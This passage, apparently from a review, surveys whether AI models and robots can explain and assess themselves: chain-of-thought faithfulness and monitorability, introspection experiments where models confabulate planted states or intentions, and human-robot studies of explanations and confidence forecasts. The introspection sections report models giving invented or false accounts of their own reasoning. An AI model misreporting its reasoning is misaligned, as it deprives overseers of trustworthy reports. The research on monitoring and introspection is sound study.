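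A model's written reasoning is likely to be more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A drone adding up the energy for twelve legs of a route may have to write down the running total, and an error in that total will then carry through to the answer. Chua and Evans suggest that models struggle with logical reasoning unless they write out the steps. Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. Young reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. A justification written after the decision cannot have contributed to it.

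Developers cannot count on reasoning to stay informative from one model to the next. In its September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### People who misreport their reasons

Psychologists had found the same difficulty in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Participants sometimes did not notice what had influenced their response, or noticed it but did not know it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people explain their choices, they are often judging which causes seem plausible. Such an explanation may be sincere, and even correct, although the person did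 not observe the process that led to the choice.

According to the summary on PhilArchive, Smith and Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their position in a form that no evidence could refute. They also cited evidence against the theory. Ericsson and Simon (1980) instead distinguished what people say while they work on a problem from the reasons they give later. They considered reports of what a person is currently attending to more dependable. Wilson later accepted that the 1977 claims had gone too far, according to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*.

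The dispute was hard to settle partly because researchers cannot ask a person the same question with and without an influence and erase the memory of the first attempt. They can do this with a language model, so they can establish much more directly what changed a particular answer. This makes the omissions harder to dismiss as experimental errors.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might have information about itself that an outside observer cannot learn from its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward* by training two models to predict the behaviour of one of them. They trained Llama 70B on questions about its own responses, such as whether its next number would be even or what the second letter of its answer would be. They trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind of facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own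 behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o.

More training data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2 per cent. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without including any questions about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

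The models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on the question closest to faithfulness, which was whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama. Llama scored 74.5 per cent and GPT-4o scored 76.5 per cent. Models also failed to predict features of their own long responses, such as the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating its answer, which would explain why it succeeds with short answers and fails with long ones. Similarly, a drone could run its planner on a hypothetical ridge and correctly predict that it would turn back, without identifying what makes the planner turn back.

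*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests that such advantages could arise without introspection, because two models with different training data or learning tendencies may differ in how well they predict a given set of answers. The later benchmark study *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, but that this ability does not transfer easily between tasks. An engineer would therefore have to test a system's self-knowledge on the task it will perform.

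### Reporting a planted state

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a model's reports of its internal states by inserting the states himself. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, as it prepared to write about a word such as "dust". He subtracted its average activations for other words, leaving a pattern that represented dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

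With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected an injected pattern and named the concept it represented in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the concept from its own text. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

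The model still usually failed. In one trial, where the planted concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. It also described its supposed experience of the injections in detail, which Lindsey could not verify and thought the model might have invented. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word into the model's own response. The model normally said the word was an accident, but said it was intentional if he had planted the matching concept beforehand. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its internal state, and he could make that account false by altering the state.

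Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on where they injected the pattern, one of them, Qwen, detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections but correctly named the concept in no more than 13.9 per cent. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. They conclude that the models detect something unusual and then make up what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

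Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models even detect changes to their own states. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an altered state was also unusual. They added trials in which the written prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone directly altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detected something odd but did not distinguish a change to their own states from a strange input. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internally caused change counts as introspection if the report depends on that change through an internal route and is not a direct translation of it into words.

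The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", but the difference matters a lot in practice. An alarm that indicates only that something is odd may justify sending the drone home, but a repair requires knowing the cause.

Other results suggest that both positive and negative reports need careful controls. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made small models more likely to answer "yes" even when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and was still detectable where the model formed its answer. When trained to name the state, the model did so without error. Without that training, its reports hardly exceeded those in matched control trials, in one case by 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore affect a system's behaviour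 without appearing in its account of itself.

If a system misses most faults, its silence is weak evidence that it has none, and so is an all-clear from the drone's self-check. False alarms matter more when faults are rare. A system that raises no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true rate of almost 3 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, if 1 drone in 100 were faulty and drones reported a fifth of their faults, there would be about 15 false reports for every true one.

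## Experiments with operators in simulated missions

Researchers have used simulated missions to test whether explanations help operators make better decisions. Most of the explanations were accurate by design, because software filled in sentences from the planner's own figures or a researcher wrote them to match the robot's behaviour. The robots did not learn from the explanations, so the experiments test whether explanations improve missions by helping operators, not whether they enable self-repair.

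### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an experiment that comes close to testing both halves of the designers' claim at once. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 140. Each participant searched a simulated town with a robot on three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Using the gear took extra time, but entering a dangerous building without it killed the participant's character and sent the team back to the start.

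In three of the six experimental conditions, the robot was always right. In the other three, its camera sometimes missed gunmen, so it declared some dangerous buildings safe and was wrong 16.7 per cent of the time. The robot either gave its assessment alone, added how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or added what its sensors had detected.

The robot kept a probability for each hidden danger, updated it with each sensor reading, and chose the verdict with the best expected outcome for the teammate's health and the mission's speed. Software produced both kinds of explanation from this process by putting either the probability or the readings into a sentence template. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up a hostile conversation, the conflicting readings lowered the robot's confidence. Either explanation could therefore warn participants about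 the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

| Robot and explanation | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, none | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 4.31 |
| Faulty, confidence | 97.1% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 6.15 |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 6.07 |
| Reliable, none | 77.4% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 6.39 |
| Reliable, confidence | 94.7% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 6.18 |
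| Reliable, sensor readings | 91.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 6.57 |

Explanations significantly raised both performance and trust when the robot was faulty, but had no significant effect on either when it was reliable. The published test statistics imply that the type of explanation accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in mission success and 21 per cent in trust, once the effects of the robot's ability are removed.

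The share of recommendations that participants followed did not change significantly, but that share combines right and wrong recommendations. We can roughly estimate how often participants followed each kind from that share, the robot's error rate and the share of correct decisions. Without explanations, participants followed about 78 per cent of the faulty robot's right recommendations and 57 per cent of its wrong ones. With confidence levels they followed about 96 and 28 per cent, and with sensor readings about 91 and 34 per cent. These estimates assume that the robot was wrong on 16.7 per cent of decisions in each of these arms, but the restarts may have changed that rate. The experiment had no placebo explanation, but participants probably used the information in the explanations, because a general increase in trust would have made them follow more wrong recommendations as well as more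 right ones.

Trust scores, however, became a worse guide to the robot's ability. Without explanations, participants rated the reliable robot 2.1 points above the faulty one. When the robots gave confidence levels, participants rated them almost equally, although the faulty one still made mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the faulty robot more because the extra information made it more useful. That is reasonable, but the ratings would have done little to help a commander choose between the two robots.

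Participants who saw confidence levels also rated their understanding of the faulty robot's decision-making at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 without explanations. But a confidence percentage does not show how the robot decides, and it would not have helped anyone find the broken camera.

The increase in completed missions is harder to interpret than the increase in correct decisions. With the reliable robot, participants without explanations made more correct decisions than those who saw confidence levels, yet completed fewer missions. Across all participants, the two measures were only weakly correlated (r = 0.20), so something besides the recorded decisions must have affected which missions succeeded. Recruitment also differed between arms. After a server failure, the researchers added participants to the arms without explanations, and they later recovered the missing data. The share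 of correct decisions, which explanations raised by 15 to 20 percentage points with the faulty robot, is safer evidence.

### Better decisions with less trust

The US Army Research Laboratory based its experiments on a model of what operators need to know, called the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Jessie Chen and colleagues developed it in 2014 from the three stages of situation awareness that the psychologist Mica Endsley defined in 1988: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the model as a way to organise the information an agent should display.

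| Level | What the system shows | Example from the search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | "Flying to the river bed with 41 per cent charge" |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its choice | "Gusts have left too little charge to search both areas" |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | "70 per cent chance of covering the river bed before dusk" |

Level 2 corresponds to self-explanation, and level 3's forecast of success is a self-assessment. The model's designers expected operators who had all three levels to calibrate their trust better.

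In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested level 2 with 60 participants, whose average age was 21. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles on three half-hour missions while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from a commander. Six times per mission, an agent called RoboLeader suggested changing route to avoid a hazard. Two of the six suggestions were wrong. The commander's messages reported whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared, so attentive operators could catch the errors.

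Each group had 20 people. The first saw only the suggestion, the second also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information.

| | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and the information's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
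| Correct decisions | 78% | 87% | 82% |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

When given the reason, operators accepted wrong suggestions about two-thirds less often, an effect of roughly 1.1 standard deviations, and accepted right ones about as often as before. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected many more right suggestions too. They may have learned from the reason which of the commander's messages to check. Correct decisions rose by about 9 points overall, but this gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

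The group that made the best decisions also reported the least trust. Its trust score was significantly lower than that of the group shown the information's age, but not significantly lower than that of the group shown only suggestions. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so lower trust was arguably better calibrated. A developer who ranked the three displays by trust score would have put the one that led to the best decisions last.

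When operators saw the information's age as well as the reason, much of the benefit disappeared. An operator who learned that a report was four hours old had to guess whether it still held. Wright and colleagues attribute the result to this ambiguity and also suggest that the extra information began to overwhelm people. Overload fits the data less well, because participants who saw the information's age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. They also answered questions about their surroundings better, but this greater awareness did not lead them to better decisions about the route.

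### Explanations with little to add

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed operators the hazards on the alternative route. Access to RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency. The ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, as operators performed worse and decided faster. Differences between individuals also had a notable influence. Operators who could compare both routes on the map may no longer have needed a reason to judge the suggestion, which would mean that the value of the same explanation depends on what else is on the screen.

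Explanations also add little when a robot makes no mistakes. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to work with a robot searching a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Participants watched the robot's video feed and marked victims and structural damage on a paper map. They believed the robot was autonomous, but a trained researcher controlled it. The robot left its planned route when it met a blockage or found a new opening.

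The robot explained these detours unprompted in one arm, explained them only on request in another, and declined to explain them in a third. In a fourth arm, it explained them on request, and participants had first practised asking it questions. Each arm had 15 people, who completed two 20-minute missions.

The explanation strategy had no significant effect on the share of victims that participants identified correctly, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation (p = 0.73). It also had no significant overall effect on trust, workload or map accuracy. With 15 people per arm, a comparison of two arms has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, so smaller effects remain possible. Participants could also usually see the blockage on the video, and Chiou and colleagues note that a detour around it is hardly controversial.

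Chiou and colleagues still conclude that a moderate number of explanations works best. They base this on a regression that related performance to the number of "why" questions the robot answered and to other kinds of message. Participants decided how many questions to ask, and those who were already following the mission well may have asked a moderate number, so the questions may not have caused their success. The count also left out explanations that the robot volunteered, which the researchers recorded as ordinary updates. In the randomised comparison, which is better evidence, the robot that always explained had no significant advantage over the robot that never did.

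### Uncertain diagnoses in spaceflight

Astronauts far from Earth may have to treat a fault before mission control can reply. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, therefore studied explanations from an on-board agent designed to help the crew treat faults. An operator in this position has no video of the cause and no expert to ask, so an explanation could add more than it did in the collapsed-building mission.

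*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an agent called Daphne. Every participant completed two sessions. In one, Daphne gave basic explanations, which expressed the likelihood of a diagnosis qualitatively. In the other, it gave advanced explanations, which contained a numerical likelihood and a detailed justification. Each session included some diagnoses that were fairly certain and some that were not.

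Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and advanced explanations especially improved performance in those cases. This agrees with the scouting experiment, where explanations helped only with the robot that could be wrong. An operator can accept a diagnosis without reading further if it is clearly the most likely, but the details may change the choice if several are plausible.

Daphne's advanced explanations added justifications and also replaced a qualitative likelihood with a number, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the justifications. A number alone may help, as the confidence levels did in the scouting experiment. A session with the number but no justification would separate the two effects. The experiment also had no session without explanations, so it only compares brief explanations with fuller ones.

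*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a dynamic simulator by assessing performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and participants' preferences. Measuring these separately lets researchers check whether people prefer the type of explanation that helps them most.

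### Studies without a mission outcome

The Autonomous Squad Member experiment by Boyce and colleagues tested all three levels of the transparency model. In it, 45 students watched an icon of a small ground vehicle move across a map with a squad of soldiers, and answered questions about the vehicle. They could not redirect it and had no mission to complete.

One group saw icons for the state of the vehicle's battery, communications, sensors and mechanical parts. A second group also saw map zones, such as rough terrain or radio jamming, that explained changes in the vehicle's state. A third group saw the zones, a forecast of the vehicle's state at the end of the route, and which zones were uncertain.

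The groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent on the questions that every group could answer from its display. When asked why the vehicle's resources had fallen, people answered correctly 31 per cent of the time with icons alone and 86 per cent with the zones, but the display with icons alone did not contain the answer. The difference shows that people could read the zones, which they would need to do to make a better decision, but it doesn't show that they would make one.

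The evidence on trust is weak. On one questionnaire, trust rose by 3.5 points in the group that saw the zones without forecasts and fell slightly in the other two. These changes differed just significantly across the three groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly after correction. A second questionnaire, also given before and after the task, showed no such difference. On a third, given only afterwards, both groups that saw zones reported more trust than the group that saw only icons.

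Researchers can learn more from such a study if they also record decisions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of presenting explanations to people who oversee a system that detects attacks on drones. It measures understanding and trust, and records participants' decisions before and after they use the interface. From these decisions it calculates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two measures of appropriate reliance described earlier. Researchers would still need to run a mission to find out whether the drone completes its flight.

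### Performance and trust compared

The table lists the robot and convoy experiments by how often the system gave wrong advice. For the convoy, it covers the first experiment and compares each kind of explanation with the suggestion alone.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, faulty robot | 17% | Rose | Rose |
| Wang and colleagues, reliable robot | None | No significant change | No significant change |
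| Wright and colleagues, reason | 33% | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | Lower, not significantly |
| Wright and colleagues, reason and age | 33% | Little improvement | Slightly higher, not significantly |
| Chiou and colleagues | None | No significant change | No significant change |
| Boyce and colleagues | No advice given | Not measured | Rose on some questionnaires |

Explanations clearly improved decisions only where the system made mistakes and the explanation helped the operator spot them. Even then, trust rose for the faulty scouting robot but tended to fall for RoboLeader, although operators judged both systems' advice more accurately with explanations than without. Performance can therefore improve whether trust rises or falls, and measuring one cannot substitute for measuring the other.

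The scouting and convoy experiments also differ in ways that could explain their different results. The scouting robot's confidence levels and readings let participants use a faulty robot safely. RoboLeader's reasons exposed its mistakes but did not show how likely each suggestion was to be wrong, so operators had to check the suggestions themselves. They also rated RoboLeader as significantly less usable when it gave its reasons.

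### Time, workload and inexperienced operators

Explanations take time to read, and these experiments did little to measure how that time affects a mission. Average decision times in the convoy simulation differed by less than a second between the three groups, but the simulation paused from when participants acknowledged a suggestion until they accepted or rejected it. A slower decision therefore would not have delayed the convoy or exposed it to danger, whereas a real convoy would keep moving or have to stop and wait.

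Small delays matter more when one operator supervises several machines. Suppose an operator oversees six drones, and each needs a decision every two minutes. If each decision takes 15 seconds, the operator is busy for 90 of every 120 seconds. If reading an explanation adds 8 seconds to each, the six decisions take 138 seconds and the operator falls behind. Explanations could then reduce the number of completed missions even if they improved every decision, because some decisions would come too late.

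*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explanation, with an average of 285 participants. In several of these studies, explanations increased trust and reliance, but in others they slowed people down or increased their mental load, particularly when people received several types of explanation at once. In some cases, they did not improve trust either. However, reported workload did not differ significantly between conditions in the first convoy experiment, the collapsed-building study or the squad-vehicle study. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that transparency can raise both workload and situation awareness, so a designer may have to accept a higher workload to improve situation awareness.

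Letting operators ask for explanations avoids unwanted messages but creates more work for them. Chiou and colleagues point out that operators must work out what they need, form a question, send it, watch for the reply and process it. If the robot sends the information unprompted, they only have to notice and process it. In pilot tests, most participants did not ask for information, so the researchers added the condition with practice. Practice led people to ask more questions, but these were about the robot's location and progress, not its reasons.

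A system could instead explain itself only when the operator is likely to need it. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, explanations work better when a specific need triggers them than when they run continuously. Such triggers include low confidence, a complex situation or a high-risk action. But a trigger based on low confidence fails if the system is confidently wrong, as the search drone with the outdated wind forecast might be.

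Most of the participants had little experience of the work they were simulating. Of the 140 people in the scouting experiment, three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue, and one had taken part in such a mission. The participants in the collapsed-building experiment were mostly students. Experienced operators may respond differently, because they can judge many plans without help and have routines that a new display may interrupt. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, heatmap explanations reduced mental workload, but the benefit seemed greater for less experienced users, and some experienced controllers preferred an AI that gave no explanation. Experiments with novices may therefore overestimate the benefit to professionals, but they could also underestimate it if experts can recognise flaws in the drone's reasoning that students would miss.

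Researchers also exclude some people who would cause problems in a real mission. Wright and colleagues required participants to score at least 90 per cent on tests of the controls before starting, and excluded three who fell asleep during their session. Both are sensible ways to get clean data, but an operator on a long search may also lose concentration and miss an explanation.

The experiments were also too short to show whether explanations help teams improve quickly. Chiou and colleagues found that participants identified a larger share of victims on their second mission, even though it was harder. The improvement did not depend significantly on how the robot explained itself (p = 0.90), and practice alone is enough to account for it. Wang and colleagues combined the results of three missions, so readers cannot tell from the published averages whether performance improved from one mission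 to the next.

Scores in a simulator depend on the penalties its designers choose. In the scouting game, protective gear took 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Participants who ignored a correct "safe" verdict therefore lost a minute, while those who believed a wrong one had to restart and search the whole town again. If the gear took ten minutes, or if a mistake killed a real soldier, participants might follow the same robot's advice at very different rates.

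## Experiments with robots that forecast their own success

A robot that forecasts its own success has some self-reflexivity, because it must represent how it makes decisions and work out their likely results. Unlike the explanations in the operator experiments, the forecast doesn't give reasons for any particular action. But researchers can check a forecast much more easily than an explanation, by comparing it with what happened on the mission.

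A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of missions, pᵢ is the forecast probability of success on mission i, and oᵢ is 1 if the mission succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. Suppose two drones each succeed on 60 of 100 missions. One forecasts 60 per cent every time and scores 0.24. The other forecasts 90 per cent for 60 missions, of which 54 succeed, and 15 per cent for 40 missions, of which 6 succeed, and scores 0.105. Both drones are perfectly calibrated, but the first drone's forecasts don't help the operator decide which missions to fly.

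*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Brier score does not measure how well a robot performs its task. A drone that failed every mission and always forecast failure would get a perfect score of zero. Accurate forecasts could still improve mission performance by helping operators choose better missions or decide when to take over, or by making the robot itself more capable.

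### How a robot makes a forecast

Israelsen and colleagues use a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), which divides a robot's confidence into five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of its planner, the validity of its model, how well its goals match the user's intentions, and its past experience. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), FaMSeC makes it unnecessary for experts to assign confidence values in advance for every situation, as an earlier approach required. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for the outcome and planner factors and suggest approaches to the other three.

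For the outcome factor, the operator sets the minimum acceptable result, z*. The robot simulates the mission many times, using its own decision-making policy and its model of the world, and records the result z of each run. It then calculates two averages over all the runs:

U = average of max(z − z*, 0)

L = average of max(z* − z, 0)

U is the average amount by which runs exceed the goal, and L is the average amount by which they fall short. In its simplest form, the score for outcome assessment is:

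Score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score is −1 if every run falls short of the goal and +1 if every run exceeds it. The robot usually reports the score in words, such as "good confidence".

Suppose the operator wants the search drone to cover at least 60 hectares before dusk. In 100 simulated flights, it covers 80 hectares in 70 flights and 40 hectares in the other 30. U is 0.7 × 20 = 14, L is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the score is 8/20, or 0.4. The table shows how the score changes if the bad flights cover less area or the operator asks for more.

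| Simulated coverage | Goal | U | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hectares in 70 runs, 40 in 30 runs | 60 hectares | 14 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 80 hectares in 70 runs, 10 in 30 runs | 60 hectares | 14 | 15 | −0.03 |
| 80 hectares in 70 runs, 40 in 30 runs | 70 hectares | 7 | 9 | −0.13 |

The drone meets its goal in 70 per cent of runs in every row, so the score is not a probability of success. Israelsen and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a robot is equally likely to exceed its goal by 25 points or miss it by 5. It scores about 0.67, although it fails half the time. If only success or failure matters, the robot can count the runs that meet the goal. The score is then 2p − 1, where p is the share of successful runs, and researchers can convert it to a probability and check its calibration.

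A low score may mean that the mission is hard, or that the robot's planner ran out of time to find a good route. In one simulation by Israelsen and colleagues, a delivery truck scored −1 because its plan was unfinished, although the map had several routes to the goal. The planner factor helps tell these cases apart by comparing the results expected from the onboard planner with those expected from a slower, trusted planner. The robot cannot run the trusted planner during a mission, so it uses a statistical model, trained in advance, to predict that planner's results.

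Both factors depend on the robot's model of the world, so the same error in the model can make both the plan and the forecast wrong. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare an overconfident robot to a person who knows too little about a job to notice their own mistakes.

### Choosing which missions to assign

The largest of these experiments tested whether forecasts help people choose missions. A simulated truck had to cross a road network and make a delivery before a motorcycle gang caught it. Each of 255 people recruited online decided 30 times whether to send the truck or cancel the delivery. Participants could not steer the truck. Depending on their group, they saw the truck's outcome assessment, its planner assessment, both or neither. The assessments were expressed in words.

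Participants gained 1 point for a successful delivery, lost 1 point for a capture, and lost 0.25 points for a cancellation. If the truck's chance of success is p, sending it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so a participant should send it whenever p is above 37.5 per cent.

McGinley and Ahmed write in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* that the reports had a strong positive effect on participants' scores, a weaker positive effect on trust and a negligible effect on decision time, which the researchers had expected the reports to shorten. According to Israelsen and colleagues, participants who saw both reports performed significantly better than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more. Neither account gives the size of the effects.

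The truck and its planner were the same whether or not participants saw the reports, so the gain came from the participants' decisions to send or cancel. A higher score does not necessarily mean more deliveries. Cancelling risky missions prevents failures but also some successes, as with the drone's self-check, and here a cancellation lowers the score much less than a capture does.

Israelsen and colleagues say that participants with both reports completed more deliveries on average. This could happen if people without reports had been cancelling missions that would have succeeded. Even then, part of the gain might come from people sending the truck more often overall rather than from better judging which missions would succeed.

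Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration, since the truck faced a difficult task. But a small average rise cannot show that trust varied with the truck's ability. Testing that would require comparing trust in trucks of different ability, or before missions of different difficulty.

### Deciding when to take over

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) gave 155 participants more control over a simulated robot, which they guided across a grid with hidden hazards. Craters ended the mission, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. At any time, participants could drive the robot by hand, return control to it or abort the mission.

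Before each mission, the robot simulated the map 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received these reports and others received randomly chosen ones. Everyone also completed missions without reports. The researchers separately varied driving quality by making some robots choose at random about half the time.

Participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none, but they also aborted more often. The published test statistic implies an effect size (Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1) of about 0.15, although Conlon and colleagues report 0.22. They tested successes, failures and aborted missions together, so the result does not show that participants completed more missions. They also left out the random reports, so it does not show that calculated reports prevent more failures than random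 ones.

The points system may have encouraged people to abort. They started each mission with 5 points and lost 3 for aborting, the same as for driving 30 steps by hand, but lost all 5 for a failure.

Calculated reports had little effect on trust, which apparently depended far more on how well the robot drove. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the reports raised ratings of the robot's capability by 0.13 standard deviations and of its reliability by 0.05, and neither change was significant. Better driving raised the same ratings by 1.1 and 1.0 standard deviations.

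Participants drove more of the steps themselves when the robot reported low confidence, and they tended to do so even when the report was random. A robot with poor self-assessment could therefore lead people to take over on easy maps and let it drive on dangerous ones. The calculated reports may also have been wrong for the robots that drove partly at random, because Conlon and colleagues describe the simulations as using the normal driving policy.

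The experiment shows that people adjust their control to a forecast, but it provides less evidence about whether a forecast helps them decide when to take over. The robot issued one report before setting off, which could indicate that a map was difficult but not which stretch to drive by hand. To help people decide when to take over, a robot must update its forecast during the mission. Israelsen and colleagues describe a method in which the robot checks how likely its latest observations are under its model and repeats the outcome assessment if they are very unlikely. A drone whose model assumed light wind would rerun its simulations with the new wind speed if it met strong gusts.

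According to Israelsen and colleagues, supervisors in a study with a physical robot also performed better with such reports. Their account does not separate the benefit of updating a forecast from the benefit of having one. Testing the same robot with a fixed forecast and with an updated one would separate the two.

### Forecasts for an aircraft in wind

In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a small simulated aircraft whose model of flight was a neural network. The aircraft had 60 seconds to visit up to six targets. The researchers simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second, then calculated the confidence that the aircraft would report to a supervisor.

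| Supervisor's question | Confidence in calm air | Confidence in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40 per cent of the battery remain? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will it reach the first target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Even chance |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

The reports changed with the aircraft's capability. The aircraft finished with an average of 52 per cent of its battery in calm air and 27 per cent in wind. It almost always visited three targets in calm air, but between none and four in wind. The wind greatly affected the battery but hardly affected the average time to the first target, so a separate answer to each question is more useful than one general level of confidence.

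Conlon and colleagues argue that self-assessment can improve mission performance, but no supervisor in their study asked the questions in the table or made a decision from the answers. The researchers leave tests with people and real aircraft to future work. They calculated the reports from the same simulated missions that showed the differences in capability, so the study shows that the reports change with the wind but does not show that they correctly predict new flights.

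Twenty-five runs are also too few to justify complete confidence. If all 25 meet a goal, the score is +1, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The verbal labels add some uncertainty too, since a score of 0.6 means "very good" in the aircraft study but "good" in the grid experiment.

Updating the forecast in flight would be difficult. The simulations took about 47 seconds, most of the length of the mission, and a fixed-wing aircraft, unlike a ground robot, cannot stop while it recalculates.

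### Checking the assumptions behind a plan

A robot can also forecast success without simulating the whole mission. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, present a method for assessing a robot before, during and after a task. The robot's designers list the assumptions behind its decision-making algorithms and write a small program to check each one from sensor data. A statistical model fitted to past trials then relates the results of these checks to success.

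Cao and colleagues used this method for the table-setting robot described earlier. They ran 66 simulated trials, trained the model on 47 and tested it on the other 19, 12 of which succeeded. The model ranked successes above failures about 92 per cent of the time, and its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 8.6 percentage points on average. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 19 test trials.

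In one trial, the robot estimated its chance of success at about 5 per cent because it could not grip a block, and calculated that the chance would be 75 per cent if it could. When the robot was later able to grip the block, its estimate rose to about 75 per cent. An operator could use such a report to decide when to step in and what to fix, such as the block's position. Cao and colleagues judged the reports themselves and did not test them with users.

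The method's forecasts can be wrong when success depends on an assumption that nobody listed. Suppose ice on the propellers always makes the search drone fail, but no program checks for ice. Of the training flights that passed every check, 5 per cent had ice and 90 per cent succeeded, so the success rate without ice was about 95 per cent. If half the drones that pass every check in winter have ice, only about 47 per cent of their flights will succeed, but each drone will still report a 90 per cent chance of success.

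General checks of whether a robot's observations match its predictions can catch some problems that its designers did not foresee. For example, ice makes the motors work harder, so the robot might detect that its battery is draining faster than expected. These checks are less helpful for choosing a repair, because many faults can drain a battery.

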